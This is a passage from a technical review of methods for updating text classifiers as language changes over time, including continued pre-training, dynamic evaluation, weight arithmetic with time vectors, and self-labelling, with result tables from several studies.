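If both classes use a name equally often, the factor is 1 and the name is no evidence for either. Learning to expect the name still lowers the model's word-prediction loss, but it doesn't improve the classifier. Raising a name's predicted probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 lowers the loss on that token by log 100, or 4.6. If such names make up about 2 tokens in 1,000, the average loss falls by about 0.01, which is as much as the Reddit models gained from training on text from the right month.

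An update can also improve a classifier while barely changing perplexity. Suppose only opponents of vaccination use a certain code word, and it appears in one tweet in a thousand. Learning the word's meaning would have little effect on perplexity, but it could correct the classification of every tweet that contains the word. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to whether an update has helped a classifier.

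### Recent text combined with outdated labels

To test the case where all the labels are old, Luu and colleagues continued pre-training GPT-2 on unlabelled text from either the earliest or the latest period, then fine-tuned it on labels from the earliest period and tested it on data from the latest. The first and last score columns repeat their earlier results for old and new labels, in the same metrics.

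| Task and test period | Old labels, no extra text | Old labels, old text | Old labels, recent text | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician, 2020 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Type of a scientific term, 2010–2016 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| News summary, 2015–2016 | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Yelp rating, 2019 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 |

On the party task, recent tweets closed 8% of the gap. They helped by 3.3 points more than old tweets, so the period mattered, but the classifier was still close to guessing between two parties. The extra tweets were a random sample from Twitter, not tweets by politicians. As with the news comments on Reddit, the model could learn from them what people were talking about, but not how the two sides talked about it.

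Recent text closed much more of the gap for scientific terms, 63%, but papers from before 2000 closed 60%. Most of the gain therefore came from making GPT-2 familiar with scientific writing. A fairer comparison gives every model some scientific text. The floor is then 66.4, from old text and old labels, and the standard is 76.0, which Luu and colleagues reached with recent text and new labels. Switching from old to recent text closed about 4% of this gap.

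Neither kind of text helped with news summaries. Yelp was the exception in the other direction. New labels alone gained nothing there, but recent reviews added 4.0 points, 2.2 more than old reviews did. On the earliest reviews, old text did 3.1 points better than recent text, so matching the period seems to have mattered. Perhaps the link between wording and star ratings had hardly changed and the language model was the outdated part. However, these are small differences on a single task, and Luu and colleagues conclude that continued pre-training cannot replace labels from the right period.

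These results may understate what recent text can do if GPT-2's original training data already covered the target period. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) showed that knowledge from original training persists through continued pre-training. The study took a small GPT-2-style model trained on text up to 2022 and continued pre-training it on text from single earlier years. The adapted models still assigned "COVID-19" a far higher probability than models trained only on pre-pandemic text did. Results were similar for the names of future national leaders, even two years before those leaders took office.

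GPT-2 came out in 2019, so its training data could include text from the years covered by the science and news tests, which would leave less for the extra text to add. The 2020 tweets in the party task are certainly later than its training data, which makes that task the cleanest test of the four. Recent text closed little of the gap on that task.

### Updating with very little text

A developer who frequently updates a classifier may have only a small amount of new text each time. Agarwal and Nenkova tested this situation with the data sets from their main experiments, using each later period's texts without the labels. The usual order, pre-training on the new text and then fine-tuning on the old labels, caused a drastic drop in scores. They suspected there was too little text for stable training.

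They therefore added a step. The model first learned the task from the old labels, then continued pre-training on the new text, and then went through fine-tuning on the old labels again. The table compares this method's adaptation scores, in F1 points, with those of gold retraining on newer labels only:

| Task | BERT: new text | BERT: new labels | RoBERTa: new text | RoBERTa: new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
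| Named entities | +0.84 | +1.14 | −0.84 | +1.39 |
| Sentiment | +1.43 | +4.70 | +0.25 | +2.49 |
| News section | −0.01 | +9.37 | −1.34 | +5.83 |

BERT recovered 74% of the gain from new labels on named entities and 30% on sentiment. It recovered nothing on news sections, where new labels were worth most. For RoBERTa, the better model to begin with, the method significantly lowered the scores on named entities and gained almost nothing on sentiment. (Its loss on news sections was larger but not statistically significant.)

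Agarwal and Nenkova did not run the same three steps with old text, so BERT may have improved by adapting to the domain rather than to the new time period. That would fit RoBERTa's weaker results, because RoBERTa had already been trained on news and general web pages in addition to BERT's books and Wikipedia, but it does not explain why RoBERTa got worse. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that a procedure that helps one model will help its successor.

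### Updating the model continuously

Some researchers update a language model at short intervals as new text arrives. Loureiro and colleagues released a new version of their Twitter model every three months, each time training it on another 4.2 million tweets. They tested every version on tweets from every quarter of 2020 and 2021, which helps separate the effect of more recent text from the effect of more text.

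The version for the last quarter of 2021 had seven more updates than the version for the first quarter of 2020, which added about 29 million tweets. Its pseudo-perplexity was 1.2% lower than the earlier version's on tweets from early 2020 and 13.2% lower on tweets from late 2021. The extra training was the same in both cases, so most of the second improvement probably came from the dates of the training tweets.

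That is far more than the 1% on Reddit. The training and test tweets came from the same general stream, whereas the Reddit models were trained on news forums and tested on political ones. The pandemic also changed what people wrote about. Updating frequently was little better than a single large update. When Loureiro and colleagues trained the 2019 model on all the tweets from 2020 and 2021 at once, it did better than the frequently updated model on early 2020 and only 0.6% worse on the last quarter of 2021.

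Dynamic evaluation takes continual updating to its limit, with a model that keeps training on the very text it is reading. Its ancestors are word-count models from the late 1980s, which, according to *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (2023), kept a cache of recently used words and raised their predicted probability. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) gives the procedure for neural networks. It divides a long text into segments s₁, s₂, and so on, and starts with the trained weights θ₀. For each segment in turn:

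1. The model predicts the segment with its current weights, and this counts as its score: lossᵢ = L(sᵢ; θᵢ₋₁).
2. The weights then move a small step in the direction that would have lowered this loss: θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(sᵢ; θᵢ₋₁), where η sets the size of the step.

The score is valid because the model predicts each segment before training on it. The method requires one gradient computation per segment in addition to the prediction.

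Dynamic evaluation originally adapted a model to the topic of a single long text. *Mind the Gap* (2021) applied it to documents in order of date, so that the model followed trends from one document to the next. This slowed the rise in perplexity over time, significantly on news articles and scientific papers, but did not stop it on either of the two news collections. In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to large language models and described it as a form of memory stored in the weights. They argued that it differs little in principle from putting the earlier text in the prompt, since both condition the model on that text.

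Fine-tuning fits a classifier's output layer to the model's current internal representations. Every later update on unlabelled text shifts those representations without adjusting the output layer to match. A developer would probably have to fine-tune on the old labels again after each batch of updates. Agarwal and Nenkova settled on this order, with pre-training first and fine-tuning second.

### Evidence from larger models

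The classification experiments above used models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Two recent studies continued pre-training much larger models, but tested them on word prediction, factual questions and general abilities, not on classification with outdated labels.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text from May 2013, then updated it on later text, month by month, up to July 2024. Models forget older material when they train only on new text, so some versions also trained on text from earlier months, a technique called replay. If the model trains on B tokens for month t and a share α of them comes from new text, each of the t − 1 earlier months supplies (1 − α)B/(t − 1) tokens.

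The best balance for web text as a whole was α = 1/2, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) that shrank over the months. This model predicted web text about as well as a series of models retrained from scratch roughly every two years, using 2.6 times less computation. But it averaged 49.3 on 22 standard tasks, against 50.6 for the latest retrained model, a larger gap than the variation of about 0.3 between repeated runs of one method. As on Reddit, models that predicted text about equally well still differed in how well they performed tasks.

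Replay also helped with some subjects and hurt with others. It improved predictions of answers to mathematics questions and of the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library. It worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because much of the old text predated PyTorch. A developer adapting a model to a fast-moving subject should therefore replay less. Li and colleagues used perplexity for all their dated tests because they found that accuracy-based versions gave too little signal at this scale.

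Öncel and colleagues continued pre-training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web text collected after each model's original training data ended. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, macro F1 rose by an average of 0.043 on questions about later events and 0.027 on questions about earlier events, which the models could have known about already.

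The earlier questions work as a control for the domain gain, and splitting the results by question type makes the difference clearer. Averaged over the six models, accuracy changed as follows:

| Question type | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | +5.4 points | +4.6 points |
| Multiple choice | +0.5 points | +4.1 points |

The improvement on true-or-false questions had no visible connection to how recent the events were. On multiple-choice questions, nearly all of the improvement came on later events, so the new text seems to have supplied something that old text could not. Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on earlier events mainly to repeat visits in the web archive, which expose the model to old material again. They also report results from the best of two to nine learning rates for each model, which probably makes the method look slightly better than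 it is.

The updates had little effect on the models' general ability. Each model's average score on 13 standard tasks stayed within 0.01 of the original. Individual answers changed much more. For every 10 questions a model learned to answer, it got about 6 wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

Training on more text did not help much. For two of the three models tested, 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered text worked as well as 40 billion tokens of lower quality. In the two runs examined, scores levelled off within the first third of training.

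Öncel and colleagues fine-tuned the original and updated versions of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on identical examples of instructions and answers, and the updated versions kept their advantage on later questions. This is the most relevant result for a classifier because it shows that fine-tuning need not erase what a model has learned from recent text. It does not show whether that knowledge can make up for outdated class labels. The most direct evidence on that still comes from the small models of 2021 and 2022.

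### Where recent text is likely to help

The Reddit results suggest that recent text will be most useful when new wording points to one class. Röttger and Pierrehumbert give the example of a classifier that sorts comments by regional news site. An event in one region would fill that site's comments with names that hardly appear elsewhere, and a model trained on recent text about the event could use those names to identify the site. They also expect more benefit over decades than over the three years they studied, because slower changes in language would then add to changes in topic.

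The text should come from the people whose writing the classifier will label. Training on random tweets helped little in classifying politicians' tweets, and training on neutral news forums did not help in classifying text from partisan ones. A collection from the right source may be smaller, but it is more likely to contain the differences between classes.

Extra text from any period may help when a model is unfamiliar with the kind of text or when labels are few. A developer with a large archive could then get most of the benefit without collecting new text. Shi (2025) reports in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* that new forms of continued pre-training outperformed leading methods for combining a few labels with much unlabelled text. That result concerns scarce labels rather than outdated ones, but it fits Röttger and Pierrehumbert's expectation that pre-training would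 carry over better if its objective were closer to the final task.

Recent text is least likely to help with concept shift. If a party gives up a position it held in 2015 and its opponents take it up, the model will learn from recent tweets that people still discuss the issue. But fine-tuning on labels from 2015 will then teach it to assign the position to the wrong party, and knowing current language better may only make it repeat that error more consistently.

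## Moving a model forward in time by arithmetic on its weights

After continued pre-training on recent text, a developer has to fine-tune the model on the old labels again. Weight arithmetic avoids that step. The developer trains one model on the old labels and others on unlabelled text, then adds and subtracts their corresponding weights to get a classifier for the new period without further training.

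### Time vectors

Let θ_pre be the weights of a pre-trained model and θₜ its weights after fine-tuning on data from period t only. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, define a time vector as the difference:

τₜ = θₜ − θ_pre

The vector has one entry per weight, equal to the change fine-tuning made to that weight. Adding the vector to the pre-trained weights gives the fine-tuned model.

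Nylund and colleagues used T5, a 2019 family of language models, in three sizes of up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned hundreds of models, each on text from a single year or month. Some learned only to predict words in news articles or tweets. Others learned tasks taken from the work of Luu and colleagues, mainly summarising news (2012–2016) and inferring a politician's party from a tweet (2015–2020).

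Two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors from neighbouring years had higher cosine similarity than vectors from distant ones, and models with similar vectors did better on each other's years. The correlation between similarity and relative score was between 0.63 and 0.67 on the party and summary tasks.

Perplexity did not change linearly from month to month. A model fine-tuned on one month of news had a perplexity 4.4% below average on that month. Its perplexity was about average on the same month in other years and 0.8% above average on different months in other years. This seasonal pattern is small, but it complicates any method that extends a trend from one month to the next.

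### Filling a gap between two labelled periods

Interpolation mixes two time vectors:

τ = α · τ_first + (1 − α) · τ_last, with α between 0 and 1

If a model had only two weights and its vectors for the first and last years were (4, 1) and (6, 5), an equal mix would be (5, 3). Nylund and colleagues tested such mixtures on the years in between. The table gives their averages for the 3-billion-parameter T5. The last two columns are calculated from the others, using the better of the two end-year models as the floor.

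| Task | Better end-year model | Equal mix | Best mix for each year | Model for that year | Gap closed, equal mix | Gap closed, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News text (perplexity, lower is better) | 13.84 | 13.77 | 13.75 | 13.65 | 37% | 47% |
| News summary (Rouge-L) | 38.6 | 38.9 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 8% | 41% |
| Party of a politician (macro F1) | 69.7 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 83.4 | 58% | 71% |

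The equal mix gained eight points on the party task and needs no tuning, so a developer with a gap in an archive could realistically use it. The best mix is less practical because finding it requires labels from the missing year. *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) similarly found that, with yearly models of scientific text, averages of two models from either side of 2014 did about as well on three tasks as the actual 2014 model.

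However, a mixture uses labels from two years and each end-year model uses labels from only one, so part of the gain may come from the extra labels. In this comparison, Nylund and colleagues did not include the natural alternative, a single model trained on both years' labels. They did run a related test with the smallest T5, in which they averaged the vectors of all years. On the party task, the averaged model scored 60.8 over all years, compared with 71.0 for the best single-year model and 78.5 for a model trained on all the data together.

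Combining models' predictions instead of their weights has also performed worse than joint training. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained six language models on two-year slices of web text and pooled their word probabilities. The best version averaged 49.6% on eight standard tasks, against 52.5% for one model trained on all the text.

Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, got better results by merging repeatedly during training. With enough computation, the merged models beat one trained on everything at once. The choice of starting weights for each new round of training mattered far more than the averaging formula. But these were image-and-text models learning a sequence of different tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about a single task that drifts.

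### An analogy that needs no new labels

Interpolation needs labels from both sides of the target period. To move a classifier into a period with no labels, Nylund and colleagues used an analogy: the old classifier should change in the same way as a language model changes between old and new text. Let T_old be the vector from fine-tuning on the old labels, and let L_old and L_new be the vectors from continued pre-training on unlabelled text from each period. Then

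T_new ≈ α₁ · T_old + (α₂ · L_new − α₃ · L_old)

The coefficients α₁, α₂ and α₃ set how much each vector counts. Take a model with two weights and set all three coefficients to 1:

1. The pre-trained weights are (2, 5). Fine-tuning on the old labels moves them to (6, 6), so T_old = (4, 1).
2. Training on old unlabelled text moves the pre-trained weights to (2, 6), so L_old = (0, 1).
3. Training on new unlabelled text moves them to (2.5, 8), so L_new = (0.5, 3).
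4. The change in language is L_new − L_old = (0.5, 2).
5. The estimated vector for the new classifier is (4, 1) + (0.5, 2) = (4.5, 3), and its weights are (2, 5) + (4.5, 3) = (6.5, 8).

Like continued pre-training, the analogy cannot detect concept shift. If the first weight links a policy to a party and the two parties have since swapped positions on that policy, training on new labels might give a vector of (−4, 3), but the analogy would still give (4.5, 3).

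Nylund and colleagues used unlabelled news articles to update a 2012 summarization model to each year up to 2016, and a general sample of unlabelled tweets to update a 2015 party classifier to each year up to 2020. With the best coefficients, most updated models beat the old ones, with larger gains for later years. The two larger models gained more than the smallest. But on the party task, the middle-sized model got worse on 2016 and 2017 before improving on 2019 and 2020, and the smallest did not improve at all.

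On tweets from 2020, that smallest model scored 59.0 after fine-tuning on 2015 labels and 80.0 after fine-tuning on 2020 labels. The analogy closed none of this 21-point gap. For the larger models, Nylund and colleagues chart the gains as percentages over the old classifier, so readers can't tell how close the analogy came to matching retraining on new labels.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the new text. Nylund and colleagues found, to their surprise, that multiplying the old task vector by a constant, with no language vectors, also improved many of the models. The full analogy usually did better, especially over longer gaps, but its result was the best of several hundred combinations of coefficients, compared with nine settings for scaling alone. A larger search tends to find a higher score even if the extra terms add only noise.

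### Choosing the coefficients

Nylund and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 2.2 for α₁ and from 0.1 to 0.6 for α₂ and α₃, and reported the combination that scored best on each target year. Choosing that combination requires labels from the target year, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The reported gains are therefore an upper limit on what a developer without such labels could expect from the same range of values.

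The developer could instead tune the coefficients on an earlier pair of labelled periods and reuse them. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this kind of tuning under a stricter rule that allowed no text of any kind from the future. Their extrapolation continued the model's most recent change:

θ_future ≈ θₜ + α · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

At each step, they chose the α that would have worked best one step earlier. They also tested averages of past models and a version of the latest model with all its weights shrunk towards zero. Across news text, news summaries, headlines, paper titles and two collections of images, no method consistently beat the latest model. Shrinking the weights lowered perplexity on news but did worse elsewhere, and extrapolation was consistently worse than the latest model.

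To find out why, Madaan and colleagues tuned α for news summaries on future data. The best value changed from month to month and was sometimes negative, meaning that a step backwards would have been better. The analogy might be more stable, since its direction comes from recent text rather than from extrapolation alone. Still, the result suggests that last year's best coefficients may not work this year.

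*TARDIS* (Shin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of its weights. The method averages the activations over unlabelled texts from each period, takes the difference between the averages, and adds a multiple of that difference to the activations for each new text. The sign of the multiple can depend on the task. With the smallest T5 models from Nylund and colleagues, the method raised average accuracy from 83.8% to 85.9% on naming the conference of an AI paper, from 69.4% to 71.7% on the party task, and from 78.5% to 79.0% on naming the publisher of a news article.

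The best multiples, chosen on validation data, were 1, 3 and −2. The −2 was for the publisher task, where it helped to make new articles look older to the model. Shin and colleagues suggest that moving towards the new period corrects for label shift, while moving back towards the old one helps with unfamiliar vocabulary. Their experiments with artificial shifts support this. A developer with no new labels may not know which problem is larger, or therefore which way to adjust.

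### When changes to weights can be added

Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if each weight does the same job in both. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually meet this condition, but models trained separately may not, because a network's units can be reordered without changing its output. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) therefore reorder the units of one model to match the other before they transfer a task vector.

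The analogy also assumes that changes to the weights are roughly additive, so that learning the task changes them in much the same way whichever period's language the model has learned. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption on OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published copies from different stages of pre-training. They fine-tuned each copy on mathematics problems and added the resulting vector to the final pre-trained model. Without a vector, the final model scored 65.5% on a mathematics test. A vector from a copy saved shortly before the end of pre-training raised the score to 77.1%, slightly more than fine-tuning the final model directly (75.5%). Vectors from two much earlier copies cut the score to below 20%, so adding a vector can badly damage a model when it comes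 from one that is too different.

A simpler version of the analogy has worked on a model of similar size. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes pre-training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 further on new text, then adding the weight difference from its original instruction tuning. After 500 million tokens of new text, the resulting model scored 4 points higher on average than the instruction-tuned models in the comparison. But following instructions is a general skill, so it is less likely to go out of date than the link between a tweet and a party.

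The party classifier gives some reason to doubt additivity. Nylund and colleagues replaced parts of the smallest 2015 model with the same parts of the 2020 model and tested it on 2020 tweets. Replacing the feed-forward layers improved the score by 2.7 points and replacing the attention layers improved it by 1.9. Replacing everything except the word embeddings (the weights that represent individual words) improved it by 20.9, so most of the benefit came only when the parts changed together. Replacing the embeddings alone gave no improvement, so the old classifier's problem was not simply outdated word representations.

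### Correcting the errors in pseudo-labels

Weight differences can also reduce the errors that a model learns from pseudo-labels. Lin, Li Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo2Real*, did this for speech recognition. Their experiments concern a change of domain, from one group of accents to another, and not a change of period. The method has four steps:

1. Where correct transcripts exist, fine-tune one copy of a model on them and another copy on pseudo-labels for the same recordings.
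2. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. The difference, τ, is the correction vector.
3. Fine-tune a third copy on pseudo-labels for the target recordings, which have no correct transcripts.
4. Add λ · τ to the third copy, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition models on English spoken with ten African accents. Five accents served as the source and five as the target, and then the groups swapped roles. These are the average word error rates, where lower is better. The rate can exceed 100 because words the model adds that nobody said count as errors.

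| Model | Source transcripts only | Target pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels with correction | Correct target transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 88.2 | 89.3 | 57.7 | 62.6 |
| Whisper Small | 48.6 | 47.2 | 45.0 | 41.0 |

For Whisper Small, pseudo-labels alone closed 18% of the gap, and adding the correction raised this to 47%. Whisper Tiny did better with the correction than when retrained on correct transcripts, but that retraining was a weak baseline. On one accent, the retrained model inserted 670 unspoken words, compared with 262 for the corrected model. On Hausa-accented speech, however, the correction raised Whisper Small's error rate from 58.2 to 78.0.

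Lin and colleagues chose λ on the source accents, so unlike the time-vector analogy, their method used no target labels for tuning. It assumes that the labelling model makes the same kinds of mistakes in both domains. A developer could build a correction vector from source-period texts and apply it to a classifier trained on target-period pseudo-labels, but the labelling model would have to make the same kinds of mistakes in both periods. The vector might correct a long-standing error, such as reading sarcasm as praise, but not mistakes about a code word that appeared only later, because the source period contains no examples of them.

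## Self-labelling: training on the model's own predictions

In self-labelling, a classifier trained on old gold labels assigns a pseudo-label to each new text, and a second classifier then trains on the old and new texts together. The new text therefore becomes training data for the task itself, whereas continued pre-training and weight arithmetic use it only to learn how people now write. Agarwal and Nenkova found that self-labelling improved results on all three tasks they tried, and they reported that on one task it worked better than training on new human labels. Later researchers mostly found no gain, and sometimes a loss.

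### One round, step by step

The version that Agarwal and Nenkova used has four steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on the old gold labels. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher predicts a label for every text from the new period.
3. The developer fine-tunes another model, the student, on the old texts with their gold labels and the new texts with their pseudo-labels.
4. The developer uses gold labels from the old period to decide which saved version of the student to keep, because the pseudo-labels are too noisy for a reliable check.

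Let x₁, …, xₙ be the old texts, with gold labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let u₁, …, uₘ be the new texts. If the teacher gives label y the probability q(y|u), the pseudo-label ŷⱼ is the label with the highest q(y|uⱼ). The student minimises

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) − λ · (1/m) · Σ log p(ŷⱼ|uⱼ)

where p is the student's probability and λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count as a group. Simply merging the two sets makes λ equal to m/n, because every text then counts the same. A developer who adds 50,000 pseudo-labelled texts to 5,000 gold ones in this way gives the teacher's guesses ten times the weight of the annotators' labels. Choosing a smaller λ prevents this. With no labels from the new period, however, the developer has no direct way to find the best value.

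### Hard labels, soft labels and confidence thresholds

This loss uses hard labels, which discard the teacher's doubts. If the teacher gives a tweet a 70% chance of opposing vaccination, the student trains on it as if it certainly did. A soft label keeps the probabilities and replaces log p(ŷ|u) with a weighted sum over all labels:

Σ q(y|u) · log p(y|u), summed over y

Soft labels are less likely to make the student overconfident, but the loss on them is lowest when the student copies the teacher's probabilities exactly. If the teacher and student both give a tweet's label a 70% probability, training on the soft label doesn't change the student. A hard label would push the student towards 100%, which helps if the teacher's guess was right and hurts if it was wrong.

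Many developers keep only the pseudo-labels whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 85%. If the teacher's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, this filter removes many errors. But it also favours easy texts, which tend to resemble the old training data and so contain little of what has changed.

A confidence threshold can also distort class proportions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new tweets oppose vaccination, and the teacher's confidence exceeds the threshold for 30% of those but 80% of the other 600. That leaves 120 opposing tweets and 480 others. The share of opposing tweets falls from 40% to 20%, even if every remaining pseudo-label is correct.

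*Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) tested confidence filtering on hate speech. It moved BERT classifiers between three data sets with different definitions of hate, so it tested a change of data set, not of period. Each classifier trained on its own labels for the new data for up to six rounds, using only labels with at least 85% confidence. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, fell from 0.672 to 0.647 on average over the six possible moves. Three classifiers got worse, one improved, and two stayed the same because no post reached the threshold.

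Many confident labels can also be wrong. When Shubeli and colleagues used the much larger Llama 3 as the labeller, 35% of its confident labels on one data set disagreed with the human labels. In 99% of these disagreements, Llama 3 had labelled a post hateful and the annotators had not.

Other methods try to correct pseudo-labels instead of discarding them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on which labels an example probably does not have, because such guesses are less likely to be wrong than a guess at the label it does have. Another method compares each example with similar ones and changes labels that do not fit.

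### Why a model can learn from its own output

The new information comes from the texts, and the teacher's labels let the student connect those texts to the task. The labels add no new information about which labels are right.

A teacher trained before vaccine passes existed can still classify a tweet that attacks both "mandates" and "vaccine passes" as opposing vaccination, because of its complaint about mandates. If there are many such tweets, the student learns that complaints about passes also signal opposition. It can then classify a tweet that mentions only passes, which the teacher could not. Similarly, a teacher may recognise an unfamiliar name as a person's in a phrase such as "Senator Smith said", and the student can then recognise that name in tweets with fewer clues.

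Hard labels also tend to move the student's boundary between classes into regions with few texts. They train the student to make confident predictions on the new texts, which is difficult if the boundary runs through a dense group of similar texts. Moving the boundary helps if the classes form separate clusters and the teacher labelled most of each cluster correctly, but if the teacher mislabelled most of a cluster, the student may get all of it wrong.

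*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) states a condition under which self-training works, called expansion. It requires that any fairly small group of examples in a class, together with its neighbours in that class, be at least c times as large as the group alone, where c is greater than 1. If the teacher mislabels 5% of a class and c is 3, the mislabelled texts and their neighbours make up at least 15% of the class, so the correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the errors by at least two to one. If training also encourages the student to treat similar texts alike, the student tends to learn the correct labels. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, lists other guarantees, which require well-separated classes or a good enough starting model.

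A developer cannot confirm these conditions without labels from the new period. They clearly fail for a code word such as "danced" for "got the vaccine". The teacher labels every post that uses the code word as a post about dancing, so there are no correctly labelled neighbours to correct the errors. Self-labelling then increases the student's confidence in the old meaning.

### Random and systematic errors

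Whether self-labelling helps depends more on how the teacher's errors are distributed than on how many there are. Suppose there are ten new names, each belonging to either a person or an organisation, and each name appears in 25 tweets. The teacher labels 70% of the 250 mentions correctly. For simplicity, assume the student learns one type for each name, whichever the teacher chose more often.

If the errors are random, the teacher has a 70% chance of labelling each mention correctly, whatever the name. It has about a 98% chance of labelling at least 13 of a name's 25 mentions correctly. The student therefore learns the correct type for nearly every name and far outperforms its teacher.

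If the errors are systematic, the teacher might always be right about seven of the names and always wrong about the other three. The teacher still scores 70%, but the student does too, after being trained on each wrong answer 25 times.

The student can also do worse than the teacher. If the teacher labels only 10 of a name's 25 mentions correctly, the wrong type is in the majority. The student then applies that type to every mention, and accuracy on that name falls from 40% to zero.

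### Agarwal and Nenkova's results

Agarwal and Nenkova tested self-labelling on the same data sets as continued pre-training. The table gives the adaptation scores in F1 points. The share is the gain from self-labelling as a percentage of the gain from new gold labels alone.

| Task | BERT: self-labelling | BERT: new gold | Share | RoBERTa: self-labelling | RoBERTa: new gold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
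| Named entities | +2.27 | +1.14 | 199% | +1.79 | +1.39 | 129% |
| Sentiment | +1.56 | +4.70 | 33% | +1.40 | +2.49 | 56% |
| News section | +1.14 | +9.37 | 12% | +1.01 | +5.83 | 17% |

All six gains from self-labelling were statistically significant and larger than those from continued pre-training on the same texts. But on news-section classification, where new labels helped most, self-labelling recovered the smallest share of their benefit. One possible reason is that the newspaper may have changed how it divided articles between two of the eight sections, Business and Financial, in which case the old model would have kept applying the old division. Agarwal and Nenkova did not investigate this.

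The named-entity result is the basis for their claim that self-labelling adapted a model better than human annotation did, but the two models were trained on different data. Gold retraining used 1,600 new tweets, since 400 of each year's 2,000 served as the development set. The self-labelled model used 1,600 old tweets with gold labels and 2,000 new ones with pseudo-labels, more than twice as many in total.

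When Agarwal and Nenkova trained a model on old and new gold labels together, it did better than the self-labelled one, so human labels on the new tweets still helped more than the model's own. The experiment also shows that training on old gold labels and pseudo-labels together can produce a better model than training on a small set of new gold labels alone. This is useful to a developer who would otherwise throw away the old data.

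With only a quarter of the pseudo-labels, about 500 tweets, BERT already beat the model trained on new gold labels alone. Adding self-labelled tweets from all the years in between did not improve performance further, but it did not reduce it either, even though most of the training labels then came from a model.

Agarwal and Nenkova did not test the effect of adding self-labelled tweets from the old period, so they could not tell whether the student improved because the added text was newer or just because there was more of it.

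### The failed replication on TweetNER7

*Named Entity Recognition in Twitter* (Ushio, Neves and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison on a new data set, TweetNER7. It contains 11,382 tweets from September 2019 to August 2021, with seven types of entity: people, locations, corporations, creative works, groups, products and events. Three crowd workers annotated each tweet. The researchers dropped annotations on which all three workers disagreed and checked those on which only two agreed.

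The first year supplied 4,616 gold tweets for training and the second year 2,495. Another 2,807 tweets from the second year served as the test set. The researchers also collected about 94,000 unlabelled tweets from the first year and 88,000 from the second, and had a RoBERTa model trained on the first year's gold labels label them. These are the micro F1 scores on the second year's test tweets:

| Training data | Micro F1 |
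|---|---|
| Old gold | 64.8 |
| Old gold and self-labelled old tweets | 64.7 |
| Old gold and self-labelled new tweets | 64.3 |
| Old gold first, then self-labelled new tweets | 64.5 |
| Self-labelled new tweets only | 64.2 |
| New gold only | 64.0 |
| Old gold first, then new gold | 66.0 |
| Gold from both years, same number of tweets as old gold | 66.3 |

Self-labelling did not help in any form. Training on self-labelled tweets from the new year worked no better than training on those from the old year, so there is no sign that the student learned anything from the more recent text. New gold labels did help, but only by 1.2 to 1.5 points. The models trained on self-labelled tweets differ by a few tenths of a point, which is too little to interpret because each result comes from a single random seed.

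The table also shows that whether self-labelling appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Old gold with self-labelled new tweets scored 64.3, slightly above the 64.0 for new gold alone, so self-labelling would again have beaten human labels in the comparison that Agarwal and Nenkova used. But it did worse than the old model left unchanged. New gold alone is a weak standard on TweetNER7 because the new training set is about half the size of the old one.

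The last row avoids that problem because Ushio and colleagues drew training tweets at random from both years while keeping their number constant. The gain of 1.5 points therefore comes from having some recent labels, not from having more labels. The gain is not reliable across models, though. It averaged about 0.6 points over the nine they tested, and three of the nine did worse.

### The same wrong label for the same name

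To find out why self-labelling had failed, Ushio and colleagues looked at the entities that the old model got wrong in the test tweets. They searched the self-labelled tweets for each entity's name and tallied the types the model had assigned to it there. They also varied how many days could separate the test tweet from the self-labelled one.

When the model gave a name the wrong type in one tweet, the type it gave that name most often in other tweets was usually the same wrong one. For example, if it took a new band for a person in one tweet, it tended to do so in other tweets about the band, whatever the context. The pattern hardly changed with the number of days between the tweets. More self-labelled text reinforces systematic errors like this instead of correcting them.

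The correct type was usually the model's second most frequent prediction, behind one wrong type but well ahead of the others. The model therefore sometimes found the right answer when the context was clear enough. Ushio and colleagues suggest that a better method might recover these correct predictions. A simple majority vote would instead choose the wrong type, because the model predicted it most often.

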